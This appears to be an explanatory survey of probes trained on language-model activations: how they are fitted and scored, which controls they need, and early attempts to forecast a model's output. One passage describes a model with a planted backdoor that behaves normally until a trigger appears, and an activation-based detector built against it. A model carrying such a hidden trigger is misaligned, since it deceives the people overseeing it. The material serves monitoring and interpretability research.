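# Probing model activations to predict properties of a language model's inputs and outputs

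## What a probe is and how its predictions are scored

A probe is a small predictor trained on a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Training the probe does not change the model. The probe estimates high-level properties, such as whether the input is a poem, whether a request is harmful, or whether the model's upcoming answer will be wrong. High-level properties belong to a whole passage, answer or action rather than to a single token, the small unit of text that a model works with.

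Interest in this kind of prediction comes partly from AI safety and partly from research into how neural networks work internally, which uses prediction to test understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. A probe can predict well without meeting this definition, because its builders may learn nothing about the network's mechanisms.

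### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

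Virtually all modern language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer starts by looking up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer after another; GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, by adding to each token's vector a weighted mix of what the other vectors hold. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. This running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

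h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its share. (They leave out a rescaling step to keep the formula short.) Suppose the stream held only two numbers and a token started as (0.3, 0.1). If attention adds (0.5, 0.2) and the MLP adds (0.2, 0.1), the stream after that layer is (1.0, 0.4). After the last layer, a final linear step turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

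An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer, such as the (1.0, 0.4) above. Real activations are much longer. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, each one has 4,096 numbers. A model with 32 layers that processes a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 activations. In models that write text, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the activation at the 50th token depends only on tokens 1 to 50. This matters when the aim is to predict what comes next.

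### Making a probe

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which measured how well a linear predictor could guess a picture's class from one layer of an image classifier at a time. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 at the last block. The paper compares probes to thermometers measuring many places at once, and its probes never influenced the model they measured. Researchers soon applied probes to language, at first mostly to look for grammar.

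Training a probe starts with labelled examples, say 2,000 passages, half of them fiction. The researcher runs each passage through the model and saves the activations as a vector, paired with the passage's label. A probe can learn a lot from a few hundred examples per class. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorted texts into ten emotions correctly classified 58.7% of unseen texts after training on 80 examples per emotion, and 63.6% after training on 320.

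Researchers must also choose which of thousands of activations to save. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which probes Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, uses layer 8, chosen by a sweep over the layers, at the last token of the name, the first position at which the model has processed the whole name. For sentences, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses the activation at the full stop, which earlier work had found to capture the content of the preceding sentence. The last token of a prompt serves the same purpose for the whole prompt. Researchers who try many layers should choose among them on separate validation data, because the best of 32 test scores overstates how well the probe performs.

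A probe can also use pooling, which combines many token positions into one prediction, instead of relying on a single position. Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens. Max pooling scores each token and keeps the highest score. If three tokens score −2, −1 and 3, the mean is 0 and the maximum is 3. One dangerous sentence in a long harmless document barely changes the mean. Max pooling will catch it, but will also pick up any stray high score on a harmless word. More elaborate designs, such as attention probes, learn how much weight to give each token.

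Then the researcher fits the probe, most often by logistic regression. It turns an activation h into a probability p:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single offset. The product w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. If w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation h = (1.0, 0.4) from the earlier example has a score of 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. Sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75, so the probe puts the chance that the passage is fiction at 75%. We can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

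Training finds the w and b that make the labels in the training set most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) fits a probe of this standard form at one chosen layer, without changing the language model's parameters. Alain and Bengio point out that the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. With more than two classes, each class gets its own weights, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

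The last step is to test the probe on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used in training. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable parameters. With fewer training examples than that, it can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, whatever they are, so its score on the training set is uninformative. The test can also be too easy if the data is split at random. If a data set contains fifty variants of one story, for example, a random split will put some of them on each side. For this reason, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps entire types of scenario out of training. Even that covers only some of the differences between the training data and the texts a probe is later used on, which may come from other users, languages or years. Such differences are called distribution shift.

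### Input, finished output and output still to come

The same recipe serves for three quite different targets.

A probe can predict a property of the input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, reads the last token to distinguish test prompts from the kind real users send. A probe can also predict a property of output the model has already written, such as whether a finished answer contains a false statement, or of output the model has yet to write. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), the probe gets the prompt activations that produce the first token of the response and must predict attributes of the whole response, such as its length.

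A probe is forecasting only when it predicts a property of output the model has not yet produced. Predicting a property of the input or of finished output is detection, because the text already exists. A person or a second model could read that text to check the prediction, so the probe's advantage is that it is faster or cheaper, or perhaps that it has access to something the text leaves out. A forecasting probe has no such text, so it must rely on the prompt or on something the model has computed about what its answer will be.

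Chance also limits how well a probe can forecast a model's output. The software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one prompt can lead to different answers. If a model refuses a request in seven runs out of ten, the best possible forecast of a refusal is 0.7, and no probe can do better by predicting 0 or 1. Detection doesn't have this limit, at least where people agree on the label.

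A probe can seem to forecast a response when the text already gives the answer away. A probe that reads the answer's fifth token and predicts a refusal is hardly forecasting if the first four tokens were "I'm sorry, but I". The prompt can also give the answer away, as "write a haiku" does for the genre and length of the response. For prompts like this one, a non-trivial prediction is not enough to show that the model plans its response, though *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* would conclude that from any such prediction. The conclusion needs a comparison with a text-only baseline, which gets the same text as the model but none of its activations.

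### Scores for probes

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when one class is rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a probe that labels every request harmless is 99% accurate.

Macro F1 keeps common classes from dominating a probe's score by averaging the F1 of all classes with equal weight. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, recall is the share of examples of that class that the probe labels correctly, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a probe labels every text "news" in a set of 90 news articles and 10 poems, its accuracy is 0.90, but its F1 is about 0.95 for news and 0 for poems, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

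AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC requires no threshold and does not change with the share of positives in the test set. But it uses only the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it.

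For a monitor that raises alarms, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative than AUROC. The operator decides that at most 1% of harmless requests, for example, may set off an alarm, sets the threshold to match, and measures the share of harmful requests that score above it. With 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests, this limit allows 100 false alarms, and if 80 harmful requests score above the threshold, recall is 80%. A probe with a high AUROC can still have low recall at this limit. If 5% of the harmless requests score above every harmful one and the other 95% score below every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.95, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero.

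None of these measures checks whether a forecaster's stated probabilities are reliable, but the log score does. In its usual form, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.75 for a refusal scores 0.29 if the model refuses and 1.39 if it complies. A forecast of 0.99 scores 4.6 when it is wrong. Stating the true probability gives the lowest score on average. If a model refuses 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 averages 0.61 per case, while a forecast of 0.95 averages 0.93. The natural baseline is a forecaster that ignores the activations and always states how often each outcome occurs. Beating this baseline can be difficult. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes five variants of a model that handles images and text for the answer to multiple-choice questions, and on three of the five, the probes had a worse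 log score than the baseline.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a probe assigns a probability of about 0.8 to 200 prompts and the model refuses 160 of them, the probe is well calibrated at that level. If the model refuses only 120, the probe is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated probe can still be uninformative. If 10% of prompts end in refusal, a probe that predicts 10% for every prompt is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between prompts. Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. If a probe is trained on data in which half the requests are harmful and then used where one in 1,000 is, a prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a true chance below 1%, even if nothing else differs.

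### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe can score well on held-out data even if the model doesn't encode the property. Activations carry a lot of information, including which words are in the text, and a probe with enough capacity can compute the property from that information on its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Hewitt and Liang also created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary got one random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned those tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on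 the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and is much better at memorising random tags. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and that the probe relies on it.

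*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that this control task looks nothing like language. In the task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unseen words. One argument for bigger probes is that neural networks are highly nonlinear, so we should expect them to encode some properties in ways that a linear probe will miss (Davies and Khakzar, 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*).

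Recent studies mostly use a weaker test, in which they shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe. Scores then fall sharply. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), the scores of a three-way probe of the evidence available to a model fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 to about 0.33, which is chance, across 13 models. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the AUROC of a probe for correct medical answers fell from 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.49. The study concludes that the probe detects a correctness signal and no spurious structure, but the test can't show this. Shuffling destroys every link between text and label, including superficial ones, so the scores of a probe that relied only on telltale words would also fall. The test shows only that the procedure doesn't produce high scores when the training labels carry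 no information.

A useful control preserves the link between the labels and a suspected shortcut but removes everything else a probe could learn. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning work more often than those from late positions, so a probe could score well just by recovering the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

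If the only goal is a good prediction, it doesn't matter whether the model computed the property or the probe learned to compute it from the activations, as long as the prediction holds up. The distinction matters when someone claims that the model "knows" its answer is wrong, or when the inputs change and a probe that relied on particular words stops predicting accurately.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

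Even if a probe passes every control and the property is present in the activations, the model may not use it. The information can be left over from earlier processing without affecting later layers.

The way to find out is to remove the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did so with BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a probe, took its direction w and deleted that direction from every activation:

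h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With the w and h of the worked example, h·w is 1.6 and ‖w‖² is 5, so h̃ = (1.0, 0.4) − 0.32 × (2, −1) = (0.36, 0.72). Now w·h̃ is zero, and the same is true for every other activation, so the old probe gives the same output for all texts. Elazar and colleagues then trained a new probe on the modified activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common class.

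The results differed sharply by property. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. For the beginnings of phrases, a probe had reached 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common class, so the information was present. Yet removing it barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the target word was hidden from BERT, as it had been in training, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much the model depended on the property.

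Many later studies delete only the one direction that the probe found. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a probe that distinguishes true from false premises with 77% accuracy, yet deleting its direction changed the model's output in only three cases. The model may still use the information, because other directions can encode it too, as Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose an activation holds the same fact twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read the second copy without loss. In Jiang's experiments with small sequence models, new probes recovered full accuracy after the deletion. When Jiang removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had, most of the task performance turned out to depend on representations that had seemed unused.

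Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a more recent model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They split the model's activations into 16,384 component features. Only 12 of the 100 features that the probe weighted most were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. So the probe picked up some features that drive the answer, along with many that are only correlated with it.

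A signal that accompanies a behaviour without causing it may be enough to predict that behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn against drawing causal claims from probes but accept them for detection. Their example is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for it without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They took the difference between the model's activations on contrasting pairs of text, such as a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The resulting direction identified the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, without anyone having to show that the model uses that direction for anything. However, a signal that only accompanies the behaviour can stop predicting it when the prompts or the model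 change, and a test on data like the training data will not reveal that.

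## A proposal to forecast what a model will write, and its first test on text genre

In 2023 Nicky Pochinkov, an independent alignment researcher, proposed a way to forecast in broad terms what a language model is about to write. Researchers who study models' internals mostly look at the next token, but Pochinkov wanted to make forecasts on the scale of paragraphs. He sought a team through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups work on research proposals.

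One motive was monitoring, since an operator who could see where an output was heading might stop it before it got there. Another was that a system can have a long-run tendency that appears nowhere in its weights. Pochinkov's example is a robot that walks a mile north every day. It will end up at the North Pole, but a search of its program for the goal "reach the North Pole" finds nothing. Predicting where it will end up requires modeling its path over many days.

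To create the training data, a researcher gives the model a prompt and has it write perhaps ten completions. A second language model summarises each completion as a chain of themes, for example a list of ingredients, then instructions, then a review. The researcher generates ten more completions of the same prompt to check whether the themes recur, then saves the activation at the last token of the prompt and pairs it with the themes.

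Pochinkov wanted to start with a linear predictor of only the next theme. If that worked, the next step was a small transformer that would take in several activations and output whole chains of themes. The step after that was to predict chains of actions for AI agents. The least ambitious outcome Pochinkov listed was finding, on tiny models, that none of this is feasible.

### The recipe forecast

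Pochinkov illustrated the idea with an invented forecast for a prompt that holds a recipe's title and some of its ingredients. The predictor gives 99% to more ingredients as the next theme. For the theme after that, it gives 75% to instructions, 15% to prose or a story and 8% to a rating or review, which leaves 2% for everything else. These later figures assume that ingredients did come next, so the probability of a whole chain is a product:

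| Next theme | Theme after that | Probability of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Instructions | 0.99 × 0.75 = 74.25% |
| Ingredients | Prose or story | 0.99 × 0.15 = 14.85% |
| Ingredients | Rating or review | 0.99 × 0.08 = 7.92% |
| Ingredients | Anything else | 0.99 × 0.02 = 1.98% |
| Anything else | Anything | 1% |

A single completion can't refute this forecast, because even a review has a forecast probability of 8%. To check the numbers, someone would have to run the model on the prompt 1,000 times and see whether about 743 completions go from ingredients to instructions and about 79 from ingredients to a review.

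The log score works with fewer runs per prompt, as long as there are many prompts. For the second theme, the forecast scores 0.29 if instructions follow and 2.53 if a review does. If the forecast's percentages are exactly right, its score averages 0.78, which is the best possible average. A forecaster that puts 99% on instructions and splits the remaining 1% among the other themes in the same proportions averages 1.38.

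Ten completions per prompt is a small sample for labels of this kind. Even if the table is correct, there is a 44% chance that none of the ten goes from ingredients to a review. The predictor would therefore have to learn the rarer themes from many similar prompts.

### Seven requirements

The agenda's aims, concerns and open questions imply six requirements for a framework that predicts model behaviour, though the agenda does not list them formally. A seventh comes from criticism of probing.

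1. The framework needs a vocabulary of properties that is informative and that labellers apply consistently. Pochinkov saw a risk that one-word themes would discard too much to be useful.
2. The labels must reflect the spread of possible outputs. This is why the agenda samples several completions per prompt. Ideally the predictor would give the smallest set of themes that covers every plausible continuation.
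3. The reading must come before the event. Pochinkov wanted a forecast from the prompt and the model, without running the model any further.
4. The forecast must cost less than sampling. Ten completions of 500 tokens take 5,000 runs of the model, and a probe needs only the activations from the prompt. The saving starts after training, since the training labels themselves require sampling.
5. Users must know how uncertain a forecast is. The agenda asks for a measure of this but doesn't propose a test. Calibration and the log score would serve.
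6. The predictor must generalise to new prompts, new tasks, fine-tuned versions of the model and, if possible, other models.
7. The predictor must do better than the text alone allows.

In an example from the agenda, developers fine-tune a model so that "PDF" stands for an invented sport, "Precise and Dynamic Footwork", in 10% of its answers. A predictor that uses activations should shift about 10% of its probability to sport without retraining. A predictor that uses only the prompt can't do this, because the prompt hasn't changed. This is a reason in principle to expect activations to contain information that the text doesn't. Testing whether a given probe benefits from that information requires a text-only baseline, which the agenda did not call for.

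A strong enough probe can compute a property itself, so *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions in training, requires two controls: a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences in the text. Other recent studies also include a text-only baseline. A classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than the probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), but only modestly worse in *Why2Speak* (2026) when the probe used activations from before the model's written reasoning.

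### The genre study

Pochinkov's camp team postponed forecasting and began with an easier task. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, including Pochinkov (2025), tested whether a probe can identify a text's genre from the activations the text produces.

They built one data set themselves. They wrote 68 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a tale about a machine that predicts the future, and used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, to generate more in the same style. After they removed gibberish and off-topic prompts, 669 were left. The same model answered each prompt with up to 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then split the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each chunk as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People reviewed the labels and removed mislabelled chunks.

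The paper reports 3,914 chunks in total, but the counts for the five genres add up to 3,238. It doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4 could also answer "other", which may account for the remaining 676.

The second data set is the Corpus of Online Registers of English, or CORE, a collection of nearly 50,000 web pages that linguists gathered through Google searches in 2012. Four people classified each page. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged CORE's many categories into eight and gave each text a single label.

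| | Generated texts | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Chunk, usually a paragraph | Whole text |
| Genres | 5 | 8 |
| Texts in these genres | 3,238 | 23,323 |
| Largest genre | Instructional (1,159) | News report (6,992) |
| Smallest genre | Code (290) | Instructional (214) |
| Macro F1 of always guessing the largest genre | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Best macro F1 of a probe | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The team ran each text through Mistral-7B and saved the outputs of every attention and MLP layer, as well as the residual stream. They averaged the activations over all tokens, so each text became one vector per layer. Then they rescaled every entry to the same mean and spread, trained a range of standard classifiers on 80% of the texts with almost no tuning, and tested them on the other 20%. As a control, they repeated everything with a copy of Mistral-7B in which all parameters were random.

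The probes did better than this control on both data sets, and they scored higher at deeper layers. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the lower scores on CORE to its genres being more numerous and similar to each other. This is plausible, since an opinion piece and a personal blog have more in common than a C++ program and a fairy tale.

The 0.98 probably overstates the probe's performance. The 669 prompts produced almost six chunks each, and the paper doesn't state that chunks from one answer stayed on the same side of the split. If the team split the data chunk by chunk, nearly every test chunk came from the same answer as some training chunks and shared their characters or programming task. Also, 0.98 and 0.71 are the best results from many combinations of classifier, layer and type of activation, and the paper mentions no validation set for choosing among them. This second problem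 probably matters less, though the CORE test set would hold only about 43 instructional texts, which determine an eighth of the macro F1.

The labels are also less clear-cut than a score of 0.98 suggests. In the tale about the prediction machine, where an inventor called Archimedes builds an "Oracular Apparatus", GPT-4 labelled four paragraphs narrative and one, which describes the machine's gears and pendulums, explanatory. A reader could just as well label all of them narrative. The reviewers removed mislabelled chunks instead of relabelling them, so they may also have removed many of the difficult cases.

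### What a random network can already do

A probe that does better on the trained model than on the random one could still rely on spurious correlation, though Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the better result shows it relies on "true representations". The reason a probe on a random network beats guessing at all helps explain how this can happen.

Let e(v) be the input vector of token v. For a text in which token v makes up a share f_v of all tokens, the average of these vectors is

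h̄ = Σ f_v e(v)

and a linear probe computes the score

w·h̄ + b = Σ f_v (w·e(v)) + b

The probe thus gives each token v in the vocabulary a weight, w·e(v), and adds up the weighted token frequencies. This word-counting classifier works even if the vectors are random, as long as they differ. Suppose the random vector for an opening brace is (2, 1) and the one for "said" is (−1, 1). In code where one token in ten is an opening brace, braces contribute (0.2, 0.1) to the average. In dialogue where one token in ten is "said", that word contributes (−0.1, 0.1). A probe with w = (1, 0) can distinguish the two even though the network is untrained.

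Random layers on top of the input distort this information without erasing it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested this in the same model family by searching activations for readable features. The average score was 0.844 in trained Mistral 7B and 0.679 in a copy with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random copy's above-chance score to similarities between input vectors that survive the random layers. It finds the effect stronger in Mistral because the model's vocabulary is comparatively small, at about 32,000 tokens.

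Other methods also produce seemingly meaningful results on networks with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe trained on a random BERT predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that a popular technique for splitting activations into component features produced features that scored about as well for interpretability in random networks as in trained ones.

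A control with random weights is therefore different from one with random labels. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues blur this difference by calling their random model a control task in the tradition of Hewitt and Liang.

| Control | What the researcher randomises | What a probe can still use | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The label of each text | Nothing | Chance |
| Hewitt and Liang's task | The tag of each word in the vocabulary | The identity of the word | Above chance if the probe memorises words |
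| Random weights | The model's parameters | The words of the text, with their true labels | Above chance if the words give the label away |

An above-chance score with shuffled labels points to a fault in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training set. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes for whether a model had received the real image were at least 0.99 accurate, while probes with random labels stayed at chance in every layer.

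A probe on a model with random weights normally scores above chance, so the informative number is the gap between its score and that of a probe on the trained model. The gap measures how much training helped a simple probe find the genre, but not how it helped. A trained model represents topics better than a random one, so a probe that uses topic as a shortcut to genre will also improve. CORE contains such shortcuts. When linguists trained a text classifier on it 100 times with different samples, "uk" was among the 50 strongest markers of news in 84 runs and "argentina" in 78, though neither word has anything to do with news as a genre.

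*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing trained networks with random ones, but calls passing this test a low bar and lists harder tests, such as randomising a single block of the network. One could also randomise the layers but keep the trained input vectors, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics* did for some of its networks. Any remaining gap between the trained and randomised networks would then have to come from the layers. The genre study used a fully random network for comparison, so part of its gap may come from trained input vectors that place related words close together.

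The team has since become more sceptical. It has said that the gap between the trained and the random model is surprisingly small, and that its probes rely more on spurious correlations than on meaning.

Scores rise with depth, which is somewhat better evidence that the model contributes something. Near the input, a probe on averaged activations does little more than count words, so later layers must either add information about word order and context or represent genre in a form that a simple probe can use. But a good text classifier can also use word order and context.

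### The genre study against the list

The study includes no text-only baseline, so requirement 7 remains untested. Published results on CORE give a rough idea of how well genre can be predicted from text alone. In 2021 a linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.71 over 26 fine-grained categories using only word frequencies, and 0.75 with grammatical tags added. A fine-tuned BERT later reached 0.68 on the full corpus, where a page can have none, one or several of 56 labels.

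None of these figures is directly comparable with the probe's 0.71. The linear classifiers had a harder task because they had to distinguish far more categories. But their data included only pages on which at least three of four annotators agreed, and their averages give common categories more weight, whereas the probe's macro F1 gives 214 instructional texts as much weight as 6,992 news reports. A fair comparison would train a word-based classifier on the same eight genres and the same split, which would take minutes. Without that comparison, there is no reason to think that Mistral's activations predict genre better than the words do.

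Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a separate and much smaller model that turns texts into vectors, to map their texts so that similar ones lie close together. They took the clusters in the generated data as a promising sign that models capture genre. The clusters are not evidence about Mistral's activations, but they suggest that even a much smaller model can recover a good deal of the genre information from the text.

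The genre test does not meet requirement 3 at all, because the activations come from the same text whose genre the probe predicts, so the probe detects genre rather than forecasting it. This is also true for the texts Mistral generated, because the team fed each finished chunk back into the model as a new prompt. The probe never had access to the activations from which Mistral produced the text.

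The study also can't test requirement 2, because each text has one label and there is no spread of outputs to predict. CORE's annotators often disagreed in regular ways, for instance between narrative and opinion, and linguists treat such pages as hybrids. Reducing these pages to one label discards that information, which would have been useful for requirement 5 because a good probe should be unsure about a page that divides human readers. The study reports only macro F1, which does not measure how confident the probe was.

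Because the text already exists, the relevant compute comparison is with a text classifier rather than with sampling. A classifier takes far less compute to run than a model with seven billion parameters, so a probe saves compute only where the large model has to process the text anyway.

The evidence for generalisation comes from one model and two data sets, with separate probes for each. Both data sets have an instructional genre, so the team could have trained a probe on Mistral's own instructions and tested it on web pages, but they report no such test. The study does best on requirement 1, because its genres are easy to understand, people checked the labels, and the vocabulary is the first step towards the chains of themes in the agenda. However, the five genres may not be informative enough to be worth forecasting, since an operator learns little from knowing that the next paragraph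 will be "explanatory".

### Grammaticality, and transfer to new kinds of error

Li and Kim (2026) ran the kind of transfer test that the genre study lacks, but for grammaticality instead of genre. Their paper, *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters for whether an input sentence is grammatical.

Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. They average the activations of the grammatical training sentences to get μ₁ and those of the ungrammatical ones to get μ₀. The probe's direction is the difference,

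θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe uses a direction θ, the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. It subtracts the overall mean from each activation x and classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ·x is above zero. For example, if the centred averages are (0, 1) for grammatical sentences and (0, −1) for ungrammatical ones, then θ = (0, 2), and a new sentence with centred activation (3, 0.5) scores 1 and is classified as grammatical. Because the probe fits only two averages, it can memorise little of its training data.

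For their first two experiments, Li and Kim took the test sentences from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of English sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs, each about one type of contrast. Li and Kim compared every probe with probes trained on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than the shuffled-label probes and beat them by at least five percentage points on average.

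In the first experiment, the training sentences came from a different source, the examples in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets for the smallest model and on 63 for Qwen3-14B.

Li and Kim then trained probes on one set at a time and tested each on 40 sets, so a probe trained only on verb agreement errors, for example, was also tested on sentences involving entirely different rules. Averaged over models, 56% of the combinations succeeded at the final token of the sentence. Excluding combinations where the training and test sentences concerned the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two points. However, accuracy was 6.6 points higher when the phenomenon matched.

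This transfer rules out some shortcuts that the genre study could not. A probe that had learned to associate "likes" with errors would get no help from that association on sentences about another rule. Probes on the token just before the error serve as a further control, because neither sentence in a pair has gone wrong by then. They found no signal in any of the 25 models.

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so Li and Kim also tested whether their probes were only detecting the probability the model assigns to a sentence. When they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, mean accuracy fell by 3.2 points in the worst-affected model. Grammaticality probes also worked on other properties, such as plausibility and truth, in only 11% of cases. In two Llama models, probes trained on English worked nearly as well on German, French, Russian,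 Hebrew and Chinese as probes trained on those languages, but they worked much worse in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

These probes are weak predictors, however. In five of the strongest models, even the successful probes averaged only 67% accuracy in English and 61% in the other languages, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim chose a simple probe and did not search for the best layer, so higher scores are surely possible. They wanted to find out whether models represent grammaticality at all. A small but consistent margin over guessing is enough for that, though a monitor with the same error rate would be useless.

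The study goes further than the genre study on the requirement to generalise to new tasks, though each model still needed its own probe. It also lacks a text-only classifier. Li and Kim compared the probes with the model's sentence probabilities by checking how often each measure ranked the grammatical sentence in a pair higher. The probes ranged from 13.4 points worse to 6.9 points better, and did better in larger models. This comparison helps show what reaches the model's output, but sentence probability also comes from the model, so the comparison can't show how well a classifier could do from the text alone.

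### A direct attempt at forecasting

Both studies predict properties of existing text, but the camp team also tried to forecast what a model would write. They took the first 100 tokens of texts from the Pile, a large public collection, and had Mistral continue each one for 20 tokens. A predictor used the activations from the first 100 tokens to predict either the activation at token 120 or a summary of the activations from token 100 to 120.

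The results were disappointing. The team tried simple neural networks, transformers and fine-tuned language models, with several ways of compressing the input, but all of them predicted roughly the average for every text. When the team replaced the activations with vectors from a sentence-embedding model, the predictions matched the targets only weakly.

The target may have been part of the problem. An activation contains thousands of numbers, many of which concern the exact wording at that position, and the wording 20 tokens ahead depends on random choices the model has not yet made. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (2024), Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues looked in a more promising place, the blank line just before a new paragraph, and found significant information there about the paragraph to come.

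## Reading the next paragraph before it is written

A year later, in a larger study called *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) saved a model's activations at the blank line before a new paragraph and tried to turn them into a readable version of that paragraph. This is forecasting, because the model has not written any of the paragraph at that point.

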